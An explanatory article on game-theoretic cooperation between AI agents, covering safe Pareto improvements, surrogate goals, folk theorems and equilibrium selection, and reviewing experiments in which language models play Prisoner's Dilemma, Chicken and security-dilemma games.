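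Making a crash less harmful could leave both drivers worse off. If each driver's payoff from a crash were −2 instead of −9 and the other payoffs stayed the same, going straight would be the better choice whenever the other driver did so with probability below 2/5. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance of a crash would rise from 3% to 16%, and each driver's expected payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2.

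Payments between the drivers can't produce a safe improvement if Bob has no option to concede. The outcomes (5, 1) and (1, 5) then already have the highest possible total, so neither driver's payoff can rise there without the other's falling, and each driver's 5 and 1 must stay the same. The new payoffs are a multiple of the old ones plus a constant, and the only such rule that keeps both 5 and 1 fixed also keeps −9 fixed.

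Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can still help. The drivers commit to an outcome with a total of 6, such as both swerving, and pay themselves what the original game would have given them. This leaves a surplus of 24 if both write "straight" and nothing otherwise. They sell the right to the surplus in advance and split the price. A buyer who expects the mixed equilibrium, where both write "straight" 1/36 of the time, would pay up to 2/3. Only the buyer needs a forecast, as long as the sale doesn't affect how the drivers play.

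The same idea can help a designer choose between sets of rules with several equilibria. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses it to show that one game's outcome is always better than another's without working out which equilibrium the players would reach in either.

### Surrogate goals and simulated wars

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AI systems to be able to use such improvements when their commitments are incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the center's plans and gives two main examples. In both, the parties make conflict less harmful but commit to bargain as if it were as harmful as before.

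A *surrogate goal* is a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent cares about. Suppose Bob threatens to destroy a warehouse worth 100 to Ann unless she pays him 30, and carrying out the threat would cost him 10. Ann's AI handles such demands and pays 70% of the time, so Bob expects to gain 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 10 = 18 and Ann expects to lose 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 51.

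Ann now changes the AI so that it treats losing a worthless file as just as bad as losing the warehouse. Bob would lose only 9 by deleting the file. If the AI still pays 70% of the time, he expects to gain 18.3 from threatening to delete it, so he prefers that threat. Ann expects to lose only 21, because she doesn't care about the file.

Ann and Bob both gain only if the AI gives in about as often as before. If it paid less than 69% of the time when Bob threatened the file, he would go back to threatening the warehouse. If it paid more often, Ann would save less. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent could also follow this policy without broadly changing its preferences.

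In a *simulated conflict*, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the dispute between North and South, if both know that South's army is strong, war is worth 50 to South and 30 to North. A lottery that gives South the territory with the same 60% probability as war is worth 60 to South and 40 to North.

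South would have accepted an offer of 55 to avoid a war, but it prefers the lottery to that offer. If it now refuses the offer, North gets 40 instead of 45. The lottery is a safe improvement only if South keeps accepting every offer it would have accepted when the alternative was war.

### Better off, but compared with what?

Suppose two sides fail to agree with probability 0.2, and each loses 8 in the resulting conflict. Replacing it with a conflict in which each loses 4 reduces each side's expected loss from 1.6 to 0.8, if their demands stay the same. But if they demand more because conflict is less harmful, and so fail to agree with probability 0.4, each side's expected loss is 1.6 again.

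This is consistent with the definition of a safe Pareto improvement, which compares the two kinds of conflict for the same original strategies. With the higher demands, each side would have lost 3.2 on average in the old conflict, so the replacement still reduces the loss by 1.6. But a side deciding whether to take part also has to consider whether refusing would lead the other to demand less. The replacement can therefore make all sides better off for any given demands even though one of them would rather not take part.

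This is the most serious objection to safe Pareto improvements, and DiGiovanni compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Each side can guard against it by taking part only on the condition of *participation independence*, which means that the other side makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part. Taking part then can't weaken a side's bargaining position. In the example, a side that faces a 0.4 chance of conflict whether or not it takes part will take part, because doing so reduces its expected loss from 3.2 to 1.6.

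However, even under participation independence, both sides might have raised their demands earlier because they expected the milder conflict to be available. Both would then take part and be no better off than if nobody had thought of the idea. A side that met someone unable or unwilling to take part would expect to lose 3.2 instead of 1.6.

*Foreknowledge independence* rules this out by requiring each side to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part meets the first condition, but it violates this one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the counterpart would refuse. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but the precise argument for it is unclear. The reply therefore gives a reason why each side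 might take part, but doesn't establish that having the option makes them better off.

### Agreeing on one improvement

There may also be several safe improvements. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, the drivers could use payments to add 2 to all of Ann's payoffs and leave Bob's unchanged, or the reverse. If each is sure that the other will give way, each expects 7 from the version that favours them and 5 from the version that favours the other. If both insist on the version that favours them and they end up playing the original game, they crash and get −9 each. Oesterheld and Conitzer called the problem of choosing between safe improvements the *SPI selection problem*. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on random games, allowing payments made safe improvements more common but tended to make it harder for players to agree on one.

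*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for players who submit programs that can read each other. It assumes only that each player submits the program it expects to do best given its beliefs, which may be wrong, so the players need not be in equilibrium.

In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between Ann and Bob. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, slot 2 is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and Ann and Bob both get 0. Ann may insist on slot 1 because she thinks Bob's assistant will probably give way, and Bob may insist on slot 2 for the same reason.

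A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary program as its default. When it faces another renegotiation program, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If both programs then propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its default. Here, the programs could agree to meet in slot 3 whenever their defaults clash.

To reduce the risk that the proposals don't match, each program can announce a set of acceptable outcomes, and a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome that both accept. If the defaults clash, Ann can safely accept outcomes that give Bob 1. He could have got 1 by letting her have slot 1, so her offer gives him no reason to hold out. If she also accepted outcomes that gave him 2, he might remove her favourite outcome from his own set to get one of those. Bob can reason the same way, so both sets include the outcome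 that gives each player 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, players are willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. They call these payoffs the *Pareto meet minimum*. In a dispute over how to divide something, no player then ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. They also proved that, for some beliefs, the players will do no better than this. In the meeting example, the players are guaranteed 1 each, although slots 1 and 2 would give them 4 in total.

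### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the players commit simultaneously, so neither can influence the other's choice by committing first. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but says that the work needs more checking.

It also assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. That is, a program that doesn't renegotiate must treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default. The argument for this is that if Ann withholds a fallback from anyone who demands more from her because she renegotiates, Bob would lose the fallback by demanding more. But a program that has opted out might check only whether Ann's program renegotiates, and demand more if it does. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* overview describes a later post about why agents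 might opt out, which includes signalling aggressiveness among the obstacles.

Finally, each player must be able to verify what the other's program would have done against different programs. Otherwise, Ann can't tell whether Bob's program demands more because hers is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, since others would only have to verify that an AI's goals had changed and that its owner had fully delegated the bargaining to it.

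Even with these assumptions, the published programs need repair because they offer the fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but DiGiovanni says the fix still needs a formal check.

Oesterheld has pointed out another gap, which the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses in an appendix to the agenda. In his and Conitzer's framework, a safe improvement is better for everyone than playing the original game, which is the default, but it may not be better than every other strategy a player could have chosen. For example, before agreeing to write words on paper, Ann might consider throwing away her steering wheel. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by starting from any programs the players might have submitted.

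DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no one to give approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models recommend hasty commitments or misunderstand safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's impression so far is that they mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even when given a lot of context. The Center predicts that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well evidence from current AIs will transfer to future ones.

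## Why does a theorem that allows cooperation not predict it?

Players can accept a safe Pareto improvement without predicting which equilibrium they would otherwise reach. But most theorems about cooperation show only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, we can work out exactly when one exists and what the other equilibria are.

### When retaliation is enough

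Suppose Ann and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Both use *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so each player expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

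3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting too. Economists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* if the strategies remain an equilibrium after every history, including those in which a player has deviated.

No punishment can be harsher than this one, since a player can always get 1 a round by defecting. So if δ is below 1/2, there is no equilibrium in which the players cooperate in every round. Milder punishments need a longer expected future. Tit-for-tat, which goes back to cooperating the round after the other player does, requires δ to be at least 2/3.

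### How much the folk theorem allows

Ann and Bob could also repeat a cycle of three rounds in which both cooperate twice and then Ann defects alone. Ann averages 3.67 per round and Bob averages 2. If δ is high enough, Bob accepts this because Ann would otherwise defect forever, leaving him with 1 per round.

The *folk theorem* generalises this example. Suppose the players can follow a schedule of actions that gives each of them an average payoff above the lowest the others can force on it. Then an equilibrium with those average payoffs exists when δ is close enough to 1. With two players, the lowest payoff that can be forced on a player is its security level. In the proof, the players follow the schedule and punish anyone who departs from it, much as matching programs do in a program game.

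In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann's average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to almost 4.33. Some of these equilibria require less patience than full cooperation does. For example, Ann and Bob could take turns defecting while the other cooperates. The player whose turn it is to cooperate expects 5δ/(1 − δ²) from following the schedule and 1/(1 − δ) from defecting at once, so following the schedule is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/4.

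Constant defection is an equilibrium for every δ. If Bob will defect whatever Ann does, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 in that round and does not raise it later.

*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves a folk theorem for language models that each advise many clients and see only the interactions that involve their own clients. The models can get arbitrarily close to the chosen payoffs, and none can gain more than a small amount by deviating. If one model's advice differs too much from the agreed frequencies, the others punish it for a fixed number of periods and then resume. Like the older versions, the theorem does not determine which of the possible payoffs the players will get.

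### A known last round

As we saw, players who know they will meet exactly 100 times defect in every round of every equilibrium. They can work this out by *backward induction*, which starts from the last round, where a player's choice cannot affect any later round, and moves back one round at a time.

Defecting in every round requires great confidence that the other player will do the same. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will play tit-for-tat to the end with probability p, and will otherwise always defect. If she always defects, she gets 104 against tit-for-tat and 100 against the defector. If she instead cooperates first, then copies Bob's previous move each round until she defects in round 100, she gets 302 against tit-for-tat and 99 against the defector. The second strategy is better for her if p exceeds 1/199, or about half a per cent.

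In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played 15 rounds with the same payoffs and could exchange messages. The prompts gave the current round number without indicating when the game would end. The models' average cooperation rate stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. Only the experimenters knew that round 15 was the last, so backward induction doesn't apply. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when players think the game may well continue. People who know which round is the last also tend to cooperate early, but cooperation breaks down towards the end.

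*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) pairs each game that ends at random with one whose fixed length equals the random game's average, to separate the effect of having no known last round from the effect of length. With δ = 0.8, for example, the random game averages five rounds, so the matching game lasts exactly five.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

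In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory meant to pick one equilibrium in every game. It used two criteria that can conflict. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it gives every player more. In a symmetric game with two actions and two matching equilibria, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action.

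In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag together payoff-dominates hunting hare. But hare is risk-dominant, because hunting stag is better only if the partner does so with probability above 3/4. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi abandoned that priority in a new theory in 1995, so their work did not settle which criterion should take priority.

The criteria can also conflict in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player considers only grim trigger and constant defection. Multiplying the expected totals by 1 − δ gives these average payoffs for the row player:

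| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 3 | δ |
| **Always defect** | 5 − 4δ | 1 |

When δ is above 1/2, this is a Stag Hunt. Grim trigger is the better choice if the other player uses it with probability above (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). The threshold is 69% at δ = 0.55, 50% at δ = 0.6 and 14% at δ = 0.8. Grim trigger is therefore risk dominant only when δ exceeds 3/5, although it is payoff dominant whenever δ exceeds 1/2.

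The calculation leaves out every other strategy the players could use. Payoff dominance can't settle the choice among all of them either, because Ann prefers the cycle that gives her 3.67 and Bob 2 over constant cooperation, while Bob prefers constant cooperation.

### Selection by rare mistakes

Another approach replaces the two careful reasoners with a population that adapts over time. Suppose 100 hunters meet in random pairs. Each chooses the best reply to what the population did in the previous round, but makes a mistake with a small probability ε. If everyone hunts stag, about 25 hunters have to switch by mistake in the same round before hare becomes the better choice for the rest. If everyone hunts hare, about 75 have to switch to stag. The probabilities of these events are roughly proportional to ε²⁵ and ε⁷⁵, so as ε shrinks, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

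*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) analyses a model of this kind. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies players who see only part of the record of past play, and develops a general method for finding the equilibrium that survives. In two-player games with two actions and two strict equilibria (ones where a player who switches alone does worse), both approaches select the risk-dominant one. The players need no common knowledge and very little rationality.

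This prediction concerns the very long run. If each of 100 hunters makes a mistake 1% of the time, 25 or more will make mistakes in the same round about once every 10²⁷ rounds. In practice, a population that starts by hunting stag would keep hunting stag. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes that Glenn Ellison had drawn attention to these extremely long waits.

The result also depends on what causes the mistakes. Suppose hunters are more careful when everyone is hunting stag, because they have more to lose. If their chance of a mistake is then ε⁴ instead of ε, leaving stag has a probability of roughly ε¹⁰⁰, compared with ε⁷⁵ for leaving hare, so the population spends most of its time hunting stag. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that suitable mistake rates can select any strict equilibrium, a result that *Coalitional stochastic stability* describes as a kind of folk theorem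 for selection. To predict the outcome, we would need to know how these hunters make mistakes.

### Why learning may never reach an equilibrium

These models assume that, between mistakes, the population settles into some equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no learning rule in a broad class always reaches a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. The class consists of *uncoupled* rules that adjust strategies smoothly over time and without randomness. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. The theorem doesn't assume that the adjustments are rational.

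One proof uses a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. In the only equilibrium, each chooses heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose the third player's payoffs change slightly, so that one way of differing from the first player is worth a little more than the other. To keep the third player indifferent, the first must now choose heads with a slightly different probability, say 0.51, while the other two stay at 1/2. A rule that always reaches equilibrium must stop there. But the first player's payoffs haven't changed, so under an uncoupled rule the first player responds to the same play in the same way in both games. In the original game, too, the first player must then stay at 0.51 as long as the other two are at 1/2.

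The same argument applies to each player, so none of them directly corrects its own small departures from equilibrium. Every diagonal entry is therefore zero in the matrix that describes how the players respond to small departures. The theorem requires departures to shrink exponentially, which happens only if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts. This is impossible because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero.

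An uncoupled rule uses the same information that Aumann and Brandenburger observed is enough for rational players to be in equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that reaching an equilibrium is therefore harder than being in one.

The theorem still allows uncoupled rules to reach correlated equilibria in every game, and Nash equilibria in some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium whenever one exists. But these equilibria need not be cooperative. For example, players who minimise ordinary regret in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting.

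### Why computing an equilibrium may be hard

A fast algorithm can use the folk theorem to find an equilibrium of any two-player repeated game. In *The myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010) proved that with three players the task is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game. Computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do this for every such game.

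The proof takes any two-player game and adds a third player, the *kibitzer*, who names one of the two and suggests a different action. The named player pays the kibitzer whatever it would have gained by taking that action, or receives whatever it would have lost. The payments add up to zero, and each of the three can get at least zero by responding well to the others, so each gets exactly zero in every equilibrium. If the original two players were not playing an equilibrium of their own game, the kibitzer could profit by naming one who would gain by switching. The two must therefore play an equilibrium of the original game in every round, so finding an equilibrium of the repeated game also gives one for the original game.

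Borgs and colleagues point out that this also limits learning. If their assumption about computation is right, no fast general strategy for three or more players is always a best reply when everyone else uses it. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2019), in *The truth behind the myth of the Folk theorem*, replied that a fast algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium if the players have limited computing power, can keep information between rounds, and have access to public-key cryptography.

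### One theorem and four mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of mechanism that can support cooperation. They proved a single theorem that covers all four. Suppose some combination of actions gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game does. Then the players can get those higher payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium under each of these mechanisms:

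- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability δ, which must be high enough.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round and see their new partner's full history, including whom that partner met and what those players had done before. Again δ must be high enough.
- **Mediation:** players can delegate their choice to a mediator with a published rule.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

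The proofs all use a version of grim trigger. Under reputation, for example, players defect against anyone who has defected against a partner in good standing, and they need the full history to tell such a defection from a justified punishment. In the dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues used, constant defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

Their six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, the models played a three-player public goods game and the *Traveler's Dilemma*. In that game, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. A player always gains by naming one less than the other player,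 until both name 2.

Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and paired the models in every combination. For repetition and reputation, they set δ to 0.8 and showed the models the last three rounds. They proved that these settings allow a cooperative equilibrium, though with such a short history the equilibrium under reputation may rely on empty threats. They also tested a simpler form of reputation, in which each model saw only its partner's own past games.

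The table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.32 | – |
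| Reputation, wider history | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues say in summary that all the models defected in the games without a mechanism. In their detailed results, however, GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

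They ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, and caution that individual results may not be statistically significant. The averages are based on more than 50,000 decisions, but the reported margins for repetition (0.59 ± 0.14) and mediation (0.70 ± 0.08) still overlap. The gap between contracts and reputation is much clearer.

The last column comes from a simulation in which the six models began with equal shares of a population and those with higher payoffs spread. Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed models that used the mechanism badly, and payoffs rose almost to the cooperative maximum. This is good evidence that cooperation raised payoffs among these six models. The simulation only changed the shares of existing models, so it can't show that the cooperation would survive a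 new strategy designed to exploit it. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run it for reputation, where partners change each round.

### A shorter future and more cooperation

A higher δ should make cooperation more attractive, because players have more to lose from retaliation. But when Tewolde and colleagues varied δ in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell as δ rose under the simpler form of reputation. The average payoff, on a scale from 1 for mutual defection to 2 for mutual cooperation, was 1.54 at δ = 0.7, 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9. With the wider history, it fell from 1.47 to 1.36 and then rose to 1.41. Under repetition, it showed no clear trend.

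The finding is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a cooperative equilibrium exists when δ is high enough. But it is evidence against the expectation that these models would cooperate more when given a longer future.

Part of the effect may come from the scoring. Tewolde and colleagues always ran 15 rounds and weighted each round by the probability that the game would have lasted that long, so the first round made up about 30% of the score at δ = 0.7 but 13% at δ = 0.9. Under reputation, the models cooperated more with partners who had no history than with partners who had just cooperated. If cooperation was highest at the start, a lower δ would have raised the score even if the models' behavior did not change.

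### What separated the mechanisms

The theorem guarantees a cooperative equilibrium under every mechanism, so it can't explain why payoffs ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. One likely reason is that the mechanisms require different amounts of confidence in the other players. A well-designed contract can make cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others do, and the models' proposals achieved this 81% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94% of the time in the public goods game. Under repetition, a player benefits from cooperating only if the partner is likely to reciprocate, and under reputation, only if strangers it plays later will look at its record and reward cooperation. Uncertainty about other players appeared in the models' written reasoning for 58% of decisions under reputation, more than under any other mechanism.

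The experiment's design may also have favoured contracts and mediation. Under these two mechanisms, each model proposed a contract or a mediator, and a vote selected one proposal for everybody. The vote helped the models coordinate on one arrangement, and repetition and reputation had no comparable stage. The experiment can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the contract or mediator it selected.

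In a Stag Hunt where the highest payoff was 5, the order of the mechanisms was almost reversed. The models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 and 4.96 with the two forms of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged only 3.53 with contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. The players had no reason to exploit a partner who hunted stag, so each needed only to expect the other to hunt stag, and a record of past hunts was apparently enough to create that expectation.

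## What can experiments with language models add to a theorem?

The *CoopEval* experiment measured how language models behave where theory allows several outcomes. Other experiments illustrate a result already proved, check whether an agent meets a theorem's assumptions, or reveal that the theorist's description of the situation is incomplete. Each use requires different evidence.

An experiment that illustrates a theorem needs only a game that meets the theorem's conditions and players who behave as predicted. It can show readers how the argument works or expose a mistake in the experimenter's software, but it adds no support to the theorem.

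To check an assumption, the experimenter needs a game in which agents that meet it act differently from agents that don't. A game with a dominant action works well, because no belief about the other players can justify avoiding that action. An agent that avoids it doesn't meet some part of the definition of a strategic agent. Finding out which part requires further tests, such as asking the agent to state the rules.

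When theory allows several outcomes, the experimenter has to compare groups that differ in only one respect, run enough independent trials, and use agents like those whose behavior we want to predict. The result describes those agents, and perhaps only how they respond to one wording of the question.

Experiments can show that the description of a game leaves out something that affects behaviour. For example, Lorè and colleagues found that adding unrelated text to models' prompts changed how likely the models were to switch actions, although the payoffs stayed the same.

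### A security dilemma with a known end

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) combines several of these uses. It had language models play rivals who can strike first. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting.

Chupilkin ran 20 games with each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) under each of four sets of rules. Every game stopped after ten periods, but the agents knew this under only one set of rules.

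| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown end | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown end | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents, known end | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents, unknown end, messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

The 100% rate illustrates a familiar argument. Attacking is strictly dominant in period 10, so if the agents know that the game is about to end, war breaks out by that period in every equilibrium.

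The theory does not determine when the war begins. Suppose payoffs add up over the periods, which the prompt didn't specify. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent in period 9 that expects war in period 10 gets 5 by attacking a peaceful rival and 3 + 1 = 4 by waiting, so it attacks. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so war begins in period 1. With 4, 3, 2 and 0, which have the same ranking, waiting yields 3 + 2 = 5 and attacking yields 4, so peace until period 10 is also an equilibrium. Chupilkin used a ranking so that the results wouldn't depend on particular numbers, but the timing of the war can depend on them. The 60 immediate wars are therefore evidence of how these models behaved.

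Adding a third agent makes war more likely partly because there is one more agent that might attack. If each agent attacks independently with probability a, peace has probability (1 − a)² with two agents and (1 − a)³ with three. GPT-5 Mini's two-agent games ended in war 75% of the time, which implies that a is 1/2. The rate with three agents should then be 87.5%, even if no agent changes how it chooses. For the three models that attacked in the two-agent version, the same calculation gives an increase in the average war rate from 86.7% to 94.4%, but the observed rate with three agents was 98.3%. Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent version, so its six wars in 20 three-agent games must reflect a change in how it chose.

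Chupilkin concludes that messages reduced conflict by helping agents signal and reciprocate. But agents could not read a message until the period after it was sent, and almost all the wars began in period 1. In that period, war broke out in 64% of games without messages and 41% of games with them. Of the games still peaceful after that, one of 29 without messages and one of 47 with them ended in war. The drop in conflict therefore can't come from anything the agents read from each other. It may come from the prompt's mention of a public channel, or from an agent's expectation that the other would see what it wrote, and an explanation based only on the messages agents receive would miss both.

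The agents' written reasons are inconclusive. The prompt had them give the action first and the reasoning last, so they may have been justifying choices they had already made.

### Stories, numbers and rules that exist only in a prompt

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used stories instead of bare games in *GT-HARMBENCH*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote 1,535 of them from a public catalogue of AI risks. In one story, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each story has the structure of one of six two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. Fifteen language models recommended an action for each side, and their recommendations led to the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time.

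In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average. The rate was 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. Every model read the same stories, so the payoffs alone can't explain the difference. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models defected 91% of the time on average.

The bare games illustrate the dominance argument. The stories are better suited to checking whether the models acted only on the stated payoffs, and many apparently did not. A story about autonomous weapons involves people who could die by accident, and that risk may affect a model's choice even if the payoffs don't include it. Adding the payoff numbers to the stories made the models less cooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points.

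Cobben and colleagues also found that models' success at coordinating can depend on the order of the two options, which the usual description of the game leaves out. In the coordination stories, the two sides have to choose the same option without talking, and with explicit payoffs the models succeeded 85% of the time. When the options appeared in random order, success fell by 10.5 percentage points. Some models had evidently been choosing whichever option came first, which works if both sides see the same list.

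Six of the models then read the stories with an extra passage describing new rules. Adding a mediator who recommends actions raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to 93%. As we saw, a mediator who can only recommend actions can't persuade a strategic player to take a strictly dominated one. Yet even if all the remaining failures were in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both sides must have cooperated in at least 78% of those stories, assuming every story counts equally. The models therefore violated at least one of the theorem's assumptions. They may have cared about more than the payoffs, or followed the advice without checking whether it served them.

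In Chicken, a passage about a binding contract raised the rate of crashes from 6% to 38%, and one about messages raised it to 26%. The models read that the other side would swerve, and often went straight, which is the best reply to swerving. A contract that bound both sides would have prevented this, but these rules existed only in the prompt. The crashes are evidence of what can happen when both sides hold the same false belief, but they are weak evidence about contracts.

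### People who talk to a model

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people each play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Three groups knew they were playing against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and people in the fourth played each other.

| Partner | Messages | Rounds in which people cooperated |
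|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

Theory allows all of these results. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 35%, and constant defection is always an equilibrium. The experiment measured whether people cooperated or defected.

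GPT-5.2 did little to cause the difference between the groups. It opened with cooperation in at least about 90% of games in every group. In games without messages, its play mostly resembled tit-for-tat, and when cooperation broke down, the person had defected first 99.6% of the time. Against tit-for-tat, a person who always cooperates averages 30 a round, and one who always defects averages 0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 17 = 21. People who kept defecting were giving up money, perhaps because they didn't expect the model to cooperate. One conversation may have been enough to change that expectation, though Anwar and Georgalos didn't measure beliefs.

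The group without messages and the group with human partners played in Birmingham, while the other two played in Lancaster. Differences between students in the two cities are unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between playing GPT-5.2 with and without messages. They could more easily explain the 8-point gap between human and AI partners, which shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos also didn't run a version in which people played each other without messages, so the experiment can't show whether talk matters more with an AI than with a person.

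Experiments with conversation can test whether players punish defection, as equilibria based on retaliation require. When people and GPT-5.2 could talk before every round, only half of the threats to punish led to punishment.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that another Prisoner's Dilemma experiment is unlikely to help researchers predict how advanced agents will behave in the real world. One reason is that the classic games probably appear in the models' training data, so a model that defects may have compared the payoffs or may just be repeating the textbook answer. Swapping 5 with 3 and 1 with 0 in the usual payoff table makes cooperation dominant without changing how the problem looks. A model that still defects hasn't compared the payoffs correctly.

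Another problem is that a model's choices can depend on how the game is worded, as the results with stories and bare payoffs show. If a model cooperates when the game is told as a story but defects when it is shown as a table of payoffs, it has no single rate of cooperation to report.

Many experimenters tell models to maximise their own points, as Tewolde and colleagues did in *CoopEval*. A test of a theorem requires the model to pursue the stated payoffs, and this instruction makes that more likely. But if the model then defects, it may only be following the instruction, and its defection is little evidence of how it would act for a user who gave no such instruction. Without the instruction, cooperation is hard to interpret because the experimenter doesn't know what goal the model is pursuing.

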